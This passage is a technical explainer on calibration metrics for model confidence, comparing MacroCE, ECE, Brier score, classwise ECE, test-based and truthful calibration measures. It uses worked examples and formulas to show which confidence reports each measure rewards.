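The score depends only on the difference between the mean confidence on correct answers and the mean confidence on wrong answers. It is 0 if every correct answer has confidence 1 and every wrong one has confidence 0, and 1 if these confidences are reversed. It is 0.5 if the two means are equal, which happens whenever all answers have the same confidence, whether that is 0.6, as in FLAT, or 0.01. For GRADED, the means are 0.667 and 0.5. Half their difference is 0.083, so the score is 0.5 − 0.083 = 0.417.

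Once the answers are split by outcome, the choice of bins doesn't matter. Among correct answers, every bin has an accuracy of 1 and confidence is never above that, so gaps can't cancel. ECE computed on the correct answers alone therefore equals ICE₊, and ECE on the wrong answers alone equals ICE₋. MacroCE is the unweighted mean of these two ECE scores. It differs so much from ECE more because of the split than because it removes the bins.

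Reporting the two halves along with their mean is useful because the mean can hide differences between models. In Si and colleagues' appendix, two versions of a question-answering model have nearly the same MacroCE, 44.5 and 44.8 points out of 100. The first has errors of 27.2 on correct answers and 61.7 on wrong ones, while the second has errors of 6.9 and 82.6. The second version is confident about almost everything, including its mistakes.

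### Absolute or squared error

Si and colleagues preferred the absolute error to the squared error that the Brier score uses. The absolute error stays on the same scale as confidence, so an ICE₋ of 0.25 means wrong answers have an average confidence of 0.25. Squaring gives large errors more weight. An error of 0.9 counts nine times as much as an error of 0.1 when errors are absolute, and 81 times as much when they are squared.

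MacroCE's two halves have an earlier squared counterpart, the *stratified Brier score*, which Wallace and Dahabreh proposed for data in which one outcome is rare. It consists of one Brier score for the positive cases and one for the negative cases. *Impact of class imbalance on chest x-ray classifiers* (2021) describes the score and shows why it is needed, using a dummy model that gives every image a probability of 0 for some disease. If one image in 100 shows the disease, the model's ordinary Brier score is 0.01, which looks excellent, but its stratified scores are 1 on the positive image and 0 on the negatives. The paper adds the two scores to get a "balanced" Brier score, whereas MacroCE averages its two halves.

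According to *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026), Wallace and Dahabreh modelled the pair on *sensitivity* and *specificity*, a test's accuracy on positive and negative cases respectively. MacroCE is similarly related to these two measures. EXTREME's confidence values amount to yes-or-no verdicts, which are right for four of the six correct answers (0.667) and three of the four wrong ones (0.75). The mean of these two rates is 0.708, and MacroCE is 1 minus that mean, or 0.292.

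If "positive" means that the model's answer is correct, the stratified Brier scores for the ten answers are as follows.

| Assignment | Squared error, correct answers | Squared error, wrong answers | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAT | 0.160 | 0.360 | 0.260 |
| GRADED | 0.147 | 0.280 | 0.213 |
| EXTREME | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.292 |

GRADED now comes first and EXTREME last, although the split and the equal weights are the same as in MacroCE. EXTREME's lead under MacroCE therefore depends on using absolute error, which favours confidence values at the ends of the scale.

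With either kind of error, it is easy to reduce one half to zero. *Reviving Threshold-Moving* (2016) notes that the Brier score for the rarer class falls to 0 if the model gives every case a probability of 1 of belonging to that class. In its experiments, methods that rebalance the training data had significantly lower Brier scores on the rarer class, while the paper's own method had significantly lower scores on the common one. A claim of better calibration therefore needs results for both halves. MacroCE prevents the simplest version of this problem, because a confidence of 1 for every answer gives an error of 0 on correct answers and 1 on wrong answers, which average to 0.5.

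### Empty and small groups

MacroCE is undefined when every answer in a test is correct or every answer is wrong, because computing either ICE₊ or ICE₋ would require dividing by zero. *Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) Improves Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models* (2024) illustrates the measure with such a case, in which two predictions with confidence 1 and 0 are both wrong. ICE₋ is 0.5, but ICE₊ cannot be computed because there are no correct answers.

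When one half of MacroCE is missing, the score depends on how the software handles it. If a model answers everything correctly with confidence 0.9, counting the missing half as 0 gives a score of 0.05, while using only the half that exists gives 0.1. Neither score is comparable with an ordinary MacroCE. The problem is common when researchers divide a test into small parts. For example, a model with a true accuracy of 98% has about a 36% chance of making no mistakes on 50 questions. It is sensible to report the half that exists and leave MacroCE blank.

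A very small group makes the score noisy. Each half is an ordinary average, so if the answers are independent, its standard error is the standard deviation of confidence in that group divided by the square root of the group's size:

SE(ICE₊) = s₊ / √n₊ and SE(ICE₋) = s₋ / √n₋

SE(MacroCE) = ½ √(s₊² / n₊ + s₋² / n₋)

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 20 wrong, and its confidence has a standard deviation of 0.3 in both groups. The standard error of mean confidence is 0.3 / √980 = 0.0096 for the correct answers and 0.3 / √20 = 0.067 for the wrong ones, seven times as large. The standard error of MacroCE is 0.034, so a 95% interval extends about 0.066 on either side of the score. If 500 answers were wrong, the standard error of MacroCE would be 0.0095.

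Each of the 20 wrong answers carries 49 times the weight of a correct one. Raising the confidence of one wrong answer from 0.2 to 0.9 adds 0.0175 to MacroCE, while lowering that of one correct answer from 0.9 to 0.2 adds less than 0.0004. A few errors in the answer key could therefore change the score noticeably. For accurate models, the score's precision depends more on the number of mistakes in the test than on the number of questions. Reducing the standard error of ICE₋ to 0.03 would require 100 wrong answers, which means 5,000 questions at this error rate.

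Chance inflates ECE but not MacroCE. In MacroCE, the error is always 1 − p on a correct answer and p on a wrong one, so chance can move the two averages up or down but doesn't systematically push the score in one direction.

### Averages over label classes

Other calibration measures also take averages over classes or groups, and some carry similar names. The most common kind uses *label classes*, such as "cat" and "dog" in an image classifier. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, introduced *static calibration error*, and Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond temperature scaling*, proposed the same calculation under the name *classwise ECE*. For K label classes,

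classwise ECE = (1/K) Σₖ Σₘ (|Bₘₖ| / n) × |freqₖ(Bₘₖ) − probₖ(Bₘₖ)|

Here Bₘₖ is the group of inputs whose predicted probability for class k falls in bin m, freqₖ is the share of those inputs that belong to class k, and probₖ is the mean probability the model gave class k for them. Classwise ECE covers the probabilities of all classes, including those the model didn't choose. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, says that classwise ECE "can be seen as the macro-averaged ECE", which makes it easy to confuse with MacroCE.

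Classwise ECE detects errors that ordinary ECE misses. Kull and colleagues examined an image network after temperature scaling. It was close to calibrated on its chosen answers, and a statistical test at the 1% level did not reject calibration there (p = 0.017). But its probabilities were consistently off in opposite directions for two classes, which a single temperature can't correct, and the same kind of test rejected classwise calibration (p < 0.0001).

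Classwise ECE still measures whether probabilities are right on average. Kull and colleagues warn that a classifier can score almost perfectly by predicting the overall class frequencies for every input. Such a classifier is the multi-class equivalent of FLAT, which has a MacroCE of 0.5. Classwise ECE also needs a fixed list of labels, so it does not apply to questions with free-text answers, while MacroCE only needs each answer to be marked correct or incorrect.

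Nixon and colleagues treat *class conditionality*, meaning the use of separate label classes, as one of several independent choices in designing a calibration measure. They combined these choices into 32 measures and used them to rank eight recalibration methods for a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Temperature scaling came first under ordinary ECE, while a method that recalibrates each class separately came sixth. When they computed ECE for each label class and averaged the results, that method came first and temperature scaling third. MacroCE instead groups predictions by whether they are correct, so a correct "cat" and a correct "dog" would be in the same group and a wrong "cat" in the other.

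Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, report that widely used code for static calibration error departs from the published formula by pooling the classes before computing the gaps. Suppose a model gives "cat" and "dog" a probability of 0.3 equally often, and the true frequencies in those cases are 0.2 and 0.4. The published formula gives each class an error of 0.1 at that probability, but the pooled code gives 0 because the two gaps cancel. The measure is still in use, for example in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026), so readers comparing published values need to know which version the code computes.

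### Averages over images and sources

In medical image segmentation, a network assigns a probability to every *voxel*, a three-dimensional pixel. One scan contains enough voxels to compute a binned calibration error from it alone. In *Average Calibration Losses for Reliable Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation*, Barfoot, Garcia-Peraza-Herrera and colleagues (2025) call the average of these per-scan errors "macro" and the error over all pooled voxels "micro". Their macro-average prevents an overconfident scan from offsetting an underconfident one, but errors can still cancel within a scan.

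Pooling different kinds of task can hide a lot of calibration error. Imam (2026), in *Zuse*, tested a language model that chooses among supplied options on about 20,000 questions from 11 sources in 27 European languages. Its pooled ECE was 0.016, but the average of the ECEs for each source, weighted by number of questions, was 0.035. Individual sources ranged from 0.007 to 0.091. The model was overconfident on knowledge questions and underconfident on judgements of grammar, and these errors partly cancelled in the pooled score. Some of the increase may be due to chance, which raises ECE more in small samples. But the same pattern of overconfidence and underconfidence appeared in all three sizes of the model, so chance is unlikely to explain most of it.

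| Measure | Groups | Error within each group | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacroCE | Correct answers and wrong answers | Average error on single answers | Equal |
| Classwise ECE, static calibration error | Label classes | Binned error of that class's probability | Equal |
| Macro-average in Barfoot and colleagues | Images | Binned error over voxels | Equal |
| Per-source ECE in Imam | Sources of questions | Binned error of confidence | By number of questions |

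Only MacroCE groups answers by whether they are correct. A model calibrated within each label class, image or source can score 0 on the corresponding measure while remaining uncertain, but not on MacroCE, because accuracy is by definition 1 among the correct answers and 0 among the incorrect ones.

### Testing each prediction against its bin

Matsubara and colleagues handle rare outcomes differently. They consider models that predict a yes-or-no event, such as fraud, and object that absolute gaps become small whenever the probabilities are small. A prediction of 0.49 for an event with probability 0.50 has a gap of 0.01. A prediction of 0.0001 for an event with probability 0.01 has a gap of 0.0099, although the prediction is too low by a factor of 100.

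Their *test-based calibration error* (TCE) keeps the bins but replaces the gap with a statistical test:

1. Sort the predictions into bins and count how often the event occurred in each.
2. For each prediction, use a binomial test to ask whether the outcomes in its bin are compatible with that probability.
3. Report the percentage of predictions that the test rejects.

The result ranges from 0 to 100 no matter how rare the event is. In a simulation, Matsubara and colleagues trained one model on data where the event occurred 50% of the time and another on data where it occurred 1% of the time. They tested each model on data with the same event frequency as its training data and on data with a different frequency.

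| Event frequency in training | Event frequency in test | ECE | TCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.0138 | 7.3% |
| 50% | 40% | 0.0963 | 96.1% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.0017 | 3.4% |
| 1% | 2% | 0.0139 | 92.3% |

The well-calibrated model in the first row and the model in the last row, whose predictions are about half what they should be, have almost the same ECE but clearly different TCEs.

Like ECE, TCE measures calibration, not discrimination, and it ranks the three examples in the opposite order to MacroCE. With the ECE bins used earlier for the ten answers, FLAT and GRADED both have a TCE of 0 because their confidence values match the accuracy of their bins. EXTREME has a TCE of 100% because one wrong answer rules out a probability of 1 and one correct answer rules out a probability of 0.

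TCE also depends on the amount of data. A test on a bin of 300 cases will seldom reject a prediction of 0.49 when the true probability is 0.50, but a test on 100,000 cases almost always will. A high TCE shows that many predictions are detectably wrong, but in a very large sample they may be wrong by very little.

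## Which confidence reports each measure rewards

Training, tuning or selecting a model by its score on a measure tends to produce the confidence values that measure favours. The Brier score, like any proper scoring rule, favours the true probability. ECE and MacroCE do not. Making all confidence values the same can improve ECE, while pushing them to 0 and 1 can improve MacroCE. Below, c is the reported confidence, p is an answer's true chance of being correct, and a is the base accuracy.

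### The same confidence for every answer

If a model gives every answer the same confidence c, all the answers share one bin and ECE is |c − a|, where a is the accuracy. Setting c = a brings ECE to 0, as with FLAT's 0.6. This requires a labelled sample to estimate a, but no knowledge of which answers are right. Si and colleagues' main objection to ECE is that it rewards such a constant, even though a user who sees 0.6 beside every answer cannot tell which ones to reject. In their main comparison, a constant set this way had the lowest ECE of any method. Wang and colleagues give the same reason for reporting AUROC alongside ECE.

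FLAT is calibrated because it reports 60% confidence and 60% of its answers are correct. It is equivalent to GRADED with its two groups merged, and a calibrated model stays calibrated when groups of answers are merged and each merged group is given its average confidence. With unlimited data, ECE is therefore zero for both models, even though GRADED reports a separate confidence for each group and FLAT reports only the average.

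On a finite test, the constant has an advantage. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) proves that replacing all the confidence values in a test with their mean never raises ECE, whatever the values were and whichever answers were correct. With everything in one bin, ECE is the absolute value of the total error, which cannot exceed the sum of the absolute errors in separate bins. For EXTREME, this replacement lowers ECE from 0.3 to 0.1. For ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's 87 conjectures, where every bin was overconfident, giving each conjecture the mean of 0.617 would leave ECE at 0.514 but reduce AUROC from 0.714 to 0.5. The paper also proves the same result for the other calibration measures known at the time, including continuous ones that avoid ECE's jumps.

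### Truthful calibration measures

Hartline and colleagues call an error measure *truthful* if a forecaster minimises its expected value by reporting the true probabilities. Haghtalab and colleagues introduced truthfulness for calibration measures in 2024. It is the same requirement as propriety, applied to a score that depends on a whole set of forecasts.

ECE fails the requirement badly when it uses no bins. In Hartline and colleagues' example, each event has a true probability drawn evenly from the range 1/3 to 2/3, and an honest forecaster knows and reports it. Practically no two reports are identical, so each forms its own group, and the group's accuracy is a single outcome, 0 or 1. The honest forecaster's ECE is therefore at least 1/3, and it averages 0.48. For a forecaster who always says 0.5, ECE is just the chance error in the overall frequency, which averages about 0.013 for 1,000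 events. A forecaster who always says 0.51 is miscalibrated but still has an average ECE of about 0.015.

Binning reduces the problem but does not remove it. Lu, Hartline and colleagues (2025), in *Making and Evaluating Calibrated Forecasts*, consider n events whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. With m bins, an honest forecaster, who reports the true probabilities, has an error of the order of √(m/n) from chance alone. Always reporting 0.5 uses only one bin, so the chance error is of the order of 1/√n. For 1,500 events and 15 bins, the error is about 0.031 for the honest forecaster and 0.008 for the constant forecast.

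ECE usually scores only the model's chosen answer, so a model can also lower its ECE by changing which answer it chooses. Lu and colleagues compare a forecaster who knows the true probabilities with one who gives each of k labels a probability of 1/k. Suppose there are 100 labels and the informed forecaster's top label is right 90% of the time. The uninformed forecaster's top label is right 1% of the time, with a stated confidence of 1%. Both are calibrated, so their ECE consists entirely of chance error, which is proportional to √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy)). This square root is 0.3 for the informed forecaster and about 0.1 for the uninformed one, so the uninformed forecaster's expected ECE is about a third as large, even though that forecaster is almost always wrong.

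A model that answered every question wrongly with a confidence of 0 would have an ECE, ICE and Brier score of 0. Its MacroCE would be undefined because there would be no correct answers to average over. All of these measures evaluate a model's confidence in its answers rather than the answers themselves, so none of them can replace accuracy.

A forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast can do still better. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a sequence in three equal blocks: fair coin flips, then events that certainly will not happen, then events that certainly will. If each block has 100 events and 56 of the coin flips come up 1, an honest forecaster has a gap of 0.06 on a third of the events, for an ECE of 0.02. A strategic forecaster also says 0.5 for 12 of the events that certainly will not happen,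 so that 56 of the 112 events forecast at 0.5 have occurred and ECE is 0. The Brier score gets worse, because each of those 12 forecasts has a squared error of 0.25 instead of 0, which adds 0.01 to the average.

Minimising ECE will compress confidence values if the tuning method allows it, even when nobody intends to exploit the measure. Si and colleagues chose their temperature by minimising ECE on held-out questions. They couldn't use the usual method, maximising the probability of the one correct label, because their candidate answers could include several correct ones or none. On HotpotQA, the resulting confidence values fell in the narrow band from 0.1 to 0.5.

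### A truthful repair and its limits

Hartline and colleagues also constructed a calibration measure that is truthful when all forecasts are made before any outcome is known and the outcomes are independent. Their *averaged two-bin calibration error* (ATB) works as follows:

1. Pick a boundary q at random between 0 and 1, and put the forecasts below q in one bin and the rest in the other.
2. In each bin, add up the differences between confidence and outcome, and square the total.
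3. Add the two squares and divide by n², where n is the number of forecasts.
4. Average the result over all values of q.

FLAT and GRADED both have an ATB of 0 on the ten answers, and EXTREME has 0.05. ATB is truthful because step 3 adds the two squares without dividing each one by the size of its bin. The expected square of a bin's total error is the square of its systematic error plus a chance part, the sum of p(1 − p) over its forecasts. Honest reports make the systematic error zero. The chance part adds up to the same total however the forecasts are divided between bins, so a forecaster gains nothing by moving forecasts from one bin to another. Ordinary binned errors divide by the size of each bin, which gives a forecaster a reason to put every forecast in the same bin.

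For a calibrated model, the expected ATB is its expected Brier score divided by n. Lu and colleagues prove a similar result for their version for many labels. With 1,000 answers, the expected ATB is 0.00024 for FLAT and 0.00020 for GRADED. GRADED scores better under ATB because of its extra information, but the difference is tiny and shrinks as the test grows. This shrinking is unavoidable for any measure that approaches 0 for every calibrated model. The Brier score is truthful and keeps the difference at 0.04 for any n, but it does not approach 0 for calibrated models, so Hartline and colleagues do not count it as a calibration measure.

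Lu and colleagues tested the practical effect on image networks trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs with 100 labels, saving versions of each network at many points during training. Versions with better predictions had lower ECE on their chosen labels with 2,000 bins but higher ECE with 20. The truthful measure, averaged over the labels, ranked the versions much more consistently at both bin counts and broadly agreed with the proper scores.

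Gokul and colleagues prove that when outcomes arrive one at a time, every measure that reliably separates calibrated from miscalibrated forecasts will sometimes reward a misreport. They also construct measures for which the possible gain from misreporting is extremely small. Most question-answering tests mark all the answers at the end, so the result of Hartline and colleagues, that a measure can avoid rewarding misreports in that setting, is more relevant to them.

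### What MacroCE responds to

With D for the mean confidence on correct answers minus the mean confidence on wrong ones, the form of MacroCE given in the previous section becomes

MacroCE = (1 − D) / 2

Si and colleagues define MacroCE and support it with experiments. This identity and the algebra in the next three subsections follow from their definition but do not appear in their paper.

Any constant confidence has D = 0 and a MacroCE of 0.5, and Si and colleagues measured 50.0 out of 100 for the constant confidence they tested. Reporting the average accuracy for every answer, which gives an ECE of 0, therefore doesn't give a low MacroCE. But D doesn't depend on the overall level of confidence, so a very overconfident model and a very underconfident one can have the same MacroCE. Lowering both of GRADED's values by 0.3, to 0.5 and 0.1, raises ECE from 0 to 0.3 but leaves MacroCE at 0.417.

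D depends on how spread out the confidence values are. Stretching all the values away from a fixed point by a given factor multiplies D by that factor. Moving GRADED's values twice as far from 0.6, to 1 and 0.2, doubles D from 0.167 to 0.333 and lowers MacroCE to 0.333. Then moving the lower value to 0 gives EXTREME, with a D of 0.417 and a MacroCE of 0.292. Neither change requires the model to learn anything, and AUROC stays at 0.708.

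### The best report for a single answer

The benchmark here is a proper scoring rule, for which Wang and colleagues cite a 2007 paper by Gneiting and Raftery. To see how MacroCE differs, take one answer in a large test, so large that this answer hardly affects the base accuracy. With probability p the answer is correct and adds an error of 1 − c to a group that makes up a share a of the test. With probability 1 − p it is wrong and adds an error of c to a group that makes up a share 1 − a. Leaving out a factor of 1/n, the expected penalty is

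½ × [p(1 − c) / a + (1 − p)c / (1 − a)]

The expected penalty is linear in c, with slope (a − p) / (2a(1 − a)), so an intermediate confidence is never better than both extremes. If p is above a, the penalty falls as c rises, and the best report is 1. If p is below a, the penalty rises with c, and the best report is 0. If p equals a, every report has the same expected penalty.

If a model has a base accuracy of 0.95 and one of its answers has a 0.90 chance of being correct, the expected MacroCE penalty for that answer is 1.00 for a report of 1, 0.95 for an honest report of 0.90, and 0.47 for a report of 0. The model therefore scores best on MacroCE by reporting zero confidence in an answer that is very likely correct.

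ICE's expected penalty, p(1 − c) + (1 − p)c, is also linear in c, but its slope is 1 − 2p, so the confidence that minimizes it switches from 0 to 1 at p = 0.5. Under ICE, the best confidence for the same answer is therefore 1.

| Measure | Best report | Best report at p = 0.90, a = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | p | 0.90 |
| ICE | 1 if p > 0.5, 0 if p < 0.5 | 1 |
| MacroCE | 1 if p > a, 0 if p < a | 0 |
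| Mean of the two stratified Brier scores | (p/a) / (p/a + (1 − p)/(1 − a)) | 0.32 |

ECE is missing from the table because its penalty for one answer depends on the other answers in the bin. The last row squares MacroCE's errors instead of taking their absolute values, but still gives correct and wrong answers equal weight. Squaring allows the best report to be intermediate again, but at 0.32 it is still far from 0.90. Equal weighting is therefore enough to distort the best report, even without the absolute value.

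For example, suppose a model answers 950 of the 1,000 questions on a test correctly and can distinguish a harder group of 100, with 90 correct, from an easier group of 900, with 860 correct.

| Reports | Confidence, harder 100 | Confidence, easier 900 | ECE | Brier score | MacroCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.90 | 0.956 | 0 | 0.047 | 0.497 |
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.447 |

MacroCE gives the second set of reports a better score. A user who acts on those reports discards 90 correct answers to avoid 10 mistakes, and fully trusts another 40 mistakes.

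This policy is right for some users. Giving the two groups equal weight treats accepting a wrong answer as a / (1 − a) times as bad as rejecting a correct one, which is 19 times as bad at a base accuracy of 0.95. Someone for whom it really is 19 times worse should reject every answer with less than a 95% chance of being correct. But the ratio depends only on the model's accuracy on the test. The user in the earlier example, who pays $1 for a check and $4 for a missed mistake, should check every answer with less than a 75% chance of being correct, whatever the base accuracy is.

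### Calibrated models and yes-or-no verdicts

For a calibrated model, MacroCE depends on how much the confidence varies. Among answers with confidence c, a share c are correct, so the mean confidence on correct answers is the average of c² divided by a. Writing that average as Var(c) + a² gives

mean confidence on correct answers = a + Var(c) / a

mean confidence on wrong answers = a − Var(c) / (1 − a)

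and therefore

MacroCE = ½ × [1 − Var(c) / (a(1 − a))]

GRADED has a variance of 0.04 and a(1 − a) = 0.24, which gives 0.417 again. A calibrated model scores 0 only if it is certain about every answer, and it scores near 0.5 if its confidence hardly varies. The honest reports in the test of 1,000 answers scored 0.497 because the two groups had nearly the same accuracy, so confidence hardly varied between them.

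A calibrated model's Brier score is a(1 − a) − Var(c), so its MacroCE equals its Brier score divided by 2a(1 − a). MacroCE and the Brier score therefore rank two calibrated models the same way if both are tested on the same set of right and wrong answers. The rankings can differ only when at least one model is miscalibrated, as EXTREME is. GRADED has the better Brier score (0.20 against 0.30), but EXTREME has the better MacroCE (0.292 against 0.417).

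At the other end are models whose confidence is always 0 or 1. EXTREME's MacroCE was 1 minus the mean of its sensitivity and specificity. That mean is the *balanced accuracy*, and the same relation holds for every model of this kind:

MacroCE = 1 − balanced accuracy

The link also holds for models with intermediate confidence. If a user accepts answers whose confidence is above some threshold, MacroCE is 1 minus the average balanced accuracy over all thresholds from 0 to 1. With GRADED, the user accepts every answer at thresholds below 0.4 and none at thresholds above 0.8, and balanced accuracy is 0.5 in both cases. At thresholds from 0.4 to 0.8, the user accepts the five answers with higher confidence, and balanced accuracy is 0.708. The average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.708 = 0.583, so MacroCE is 1 − 0.583 = 0.417.

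The best threshold is at least as good as the average one, so turning confidence into yes-or-no verdicts at the best threshold can never make MacroCE worse. Doing this to GRADED produces EXTREME. The same logic may help explain why Si and colleagues' method did better on MacroCE with confidence of 0 or 1 than with graded confidence.

### Older uses of the same difference

The psychologist J. Frank Yates used D to break down the Brier score in *External Correspondence* (Yates, 1982). D is the slope of the regression line when forecasts are plotted against outcomes of 0 and 1, and forecasters now often call it the *discrimination slope*. Yates wrote that the covariance between forecasts and outcomes, which is D × a(1 − a), "indexes the heart of forecasting skill."

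Yates's decomposition also shows what MacroCE leaves out. Collecting the terms that contain D gives

Brier score = a(1 − a)(1 − D)² + scatter + (mean confidence − a)²

where scatter is the average variance of confidence within the correct answers and within the wrong ones. MacroCE determines the first term, which is 4a(1 − a) × MacroCE², and is blind to the other two.

| Assignment | Term with D | Scatter | Squared bias | Brier score |
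|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAT | 0.240 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| GRADED | 0.167 | 0.033 | 0 | 0.20 |
| EXTREME | 0.082 | 0.208 | 0.010 | 0.30 |

EXTREME halves the term with D but increases scatter by more than twice that reduction, because it gives some correct answers a confidence of 0 and one wrong answer a confidence of 1.

Scatter strongly affected Brier scores among Yates's subjects. He asked 38 students and staff at two Michigan universities for the probability that the home team would win each of 20 college basketball games. The average D was 0.074, and only nine people had a better Brier score than they would have had by always giving the share of games that home teams won. One forecaster with a D of 0.026 still placed just above the middle of the group, with a Brier score of 0.243, because nearly all of their forecasts were close together. The forecaster with the best Brier score had about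 six times as much scatter, but also had a D of 0.280, which was enough to outweigh it.

Yates also complained, forty years before Si and colleagues, that researchers cared too much about calibration. He imagined two market analysts who forecast whether a stock price will rise, always giving a probability of either 20% or 70%. Analyst A is calibrated. The price always rises when Analyst B says 20% and never rises when B says 70%. Yates argued that a smart investor should prefer B, whose forecasts separate rises from falls perfectly for anyone who knows to read them backwards. But B's D is 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.5, which gives a MacroCE of 0.75, worse than any constant forecast. MacroCE rewards separation only when the higher numbers go with the correct answers, which is reasonable for users who take confidence at face value.

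Statisticians who fit logistic regressions call the same difference the *coefficient of discrimination*. They use it as a counterpart of R², the share of variance that an ordinary regression explains. The comparison works because, for calibrated models, D equals Var(c) / (a(1 − a)), the variance of the predictions as a share of the variance of the outcomes.

Medical researchers found problems with using D to compare models. The *integrated discrimination improvement* (IDI) is the increase in D when a new measurement, such as a blood marker, is added to a model that predicts disease. If correct answers take the place of patients with the disease, the fall in MacroCE is half the IDI. *A note on the evaluation of novel biomarkers* (2014), by Hilden and Gerds, warns that poorly calibrated models can look better under the IDI. In its simulation, the IDI could show an improvement over even the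 model that generated the data, which is by definition the best possible one, without any new information. According to the paper, neither the Brier score nor the area under the ROC curve can be inflated in this way. Moving from GRADED to EXTREME likewise gives an IDI of 0.25 with no new information. The title of the next article in the same journal issue states the remedy: *Net reclassification improvement and integrated discrimination improvement require calibrated models* (2014).

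### The case for taking a stance

Si and colleagues wanted confidence to "maximally differentiate correct and wrong predictions" and did not aim to reward honest probabilities. They had in mind a person who must accept or reject an answer from a search engine. A confidence of 0.4 leaves that person with the decision still to make. They preferred absolute error to squared error because squared error favours values in the middle of the range, which they considered less useful for deciding whether an answer is good.

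They also concede in their limitations section that this goal does not suit every use, because in some applications confidence "might have to be mediocre" to convey uncertainty, "rather than taking a stance as MacroCE encourages." One such application is helping a doctor decide whether a 40% chance of disease justifies a risky treatment. Another is any system that reports its confidence to several users for whom mistakes have different consequences.

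Even a user who must accept or reject does not need the model to report 0 or 1. That user can accept everything to which GRADED assigns a confidence above the base accuracy of 0.6 and reject the rest, which gives the same verdicts as EXTREME and the same balanced accuracy of 0.708. Another user with different costs can apply a different threshold to the same numbers. Recovering GRADED's 0.8 and 0.4 from EXTREME's 1 and 0 would require labelled data.

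## How the share of correct answers affects each measure

If a model always reports the same confidence q, and q is above its accuracy a, its ECE is q − a. A model that always reports 0.9 therefore has an ECE of 0.3 at 60% accuracy and 0.1 at 80%, but its MacroCE is 0.5 in both cases.

Si and colleagues gave correct and wrong answers equal weight to remove this dependence on accuracy, because even rare mistakes can seriously harm a user who trusts them. They also adopted Nixon and colleagues' requirement that a good calibration measure should not change when accuracy changes. Whether that requirement is reasonable depends on why accuracy changed.

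### Why ECE falls as accuracy rises

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, extend the argument to models whose confidence varies. They imagine two models that differ only in accuracy. Both have the same distribution of confidence on correct answers, with mean μ₁, and the same distribution on wrong answers, with mean μ₀. If every bin is overconfident, ECE is mean confidence minus accuracy, which works out as

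ECE = μ₀ − a(1 − μ₁ + μ₀)

The expression in brackets is twice MacroCE, so

ECE = μ₀ − 2a × MacroCE

For a model that is overconfident in every bin, ECE therefore falls by twice the MacroCE, in points, for each point that accuracy rises. A constant confidence has a MacroCE of 0.5, so ECE falls by one point. If MacroCE is 0.3, ECE falls by 0.6 points. For a model that is underconfident in every bin, ECE rises with accuracy at the same rate. The Brier score of a constant confidence q at accuracy a is q² + a(1 − 2q), which falls as accuracy rises if q is above 0.5.

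Yang and colleagues offer this as a limiting case, since two real models rarely differ only in accuracy. But *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern in real results, where higher accuracy went with lower ECE and lower Brier scores. The language of the question still predicted ECE after a regression adjusted for accuracy (p = 2.9 × 10⁻⁷), so accuracy did not fully explain the differences in ECE.

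### Resampling one model's answers

Si and colleagues tested the measures by resampling a question-answering model's predictions so that 10%, 50% or 90% were correct, then fitting a temperature at each level. Errors here are multiplied by 100.

| Accuracy | ECE before | MacroCE before | Temperature | ECE after | MacroCE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70.0 | 44.3 | 10.00 | 11.5 | 46.9 |
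| 50% | 34.2 | 44.5 | 4.27 | 5.6 | 42.4 |
| 90% | 8.0 | 45.3 | 0.47 | 9.1 | 47.8 |

Before recalibration, ECE fell by 62 points as accuracy rose from 10% to 90%, while MacroCE changed by one point. The published figures for 10% and 50% accuracy imply a mean confidence of about 0.90 on correct answers and 0.79 on wrong ones at both levels. With these averages, the formula above gives those two ECE values in the table. At 90% accuracy, the same averages imply an overall mean confidence of 0.89, almost equal to the accuracy, so the remaining 8 points of ECE must come from some bins being overconfident and others underconfident.

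A second test fitted the temperature at one accuracy and applied it at another. The two columns of mean confidence below are calculated from the published ICE and MacroCE values.

| Tuned at | Tested at | Mean confidence, correct | Mean confidence, wrong | ECE | MacroCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 80.5 | 47.4 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.27 | 0.21 | 63.9 | 46.9 |

On the data used for tuning, ECE had been only 7.2 in the first case and 12.2 in the second. Si and colleagues concluded that MacroCE is more reliable than ECE because it showed poor calibration throughout, while ECE varied widely for the same underlying model.

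MacroCE had to stay nearly constant in these tests. Resampling changes the number of correct and wrong answers, but it draws at random within each group, so each group's average confidence stays the same apart from chance. AUROC would also stay nearly constant for this reason, as would the mean confidence on wrong answers alone, even though the latter doesn't measure calibration. MacroCE did vary by about five points after recalibration, because a different temperature changes the confidence values.

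The second test also produced two opposite failures with almost the same MacroCE. In the first row, the model's mean confidence is about 0.90, but nine in ten answers are wrong. In the second, it is about 0.26, but nine in ten are right. Someone who trusted these confidence scores would accept nearly every answer in the first row and reject nearly every answer in the second, and would usually be wrong in both. ECE is high in both rows because the confidence is far from the accuracy.

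### What a new mix of answers does to a probability

Suppose a model is calibrated on a test where 60% of its answers are correct, and the share then drops to 10% while confidence within each group stays as it was. An answer with confidence 0.8 no longer has an 80% chance of being right, because wrong answers with that confidence have become much more common relative to correct ones. *Shift Happens* (2021) calls this kind of change *prior probability shift* and gives the correction that follows from Bayes' rule. For two outcomes, with old accuracy a and new accuracy a′, it is

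p′ = p(a′/a) / [p(a′/a) + (1 − p)(1 − a′)/(1 − a)]

With p = 0.8, a = 0.6 and a′ = 0.1, the numerator is 0.133 and the denominator 0.583, so p′ is about 0.23.

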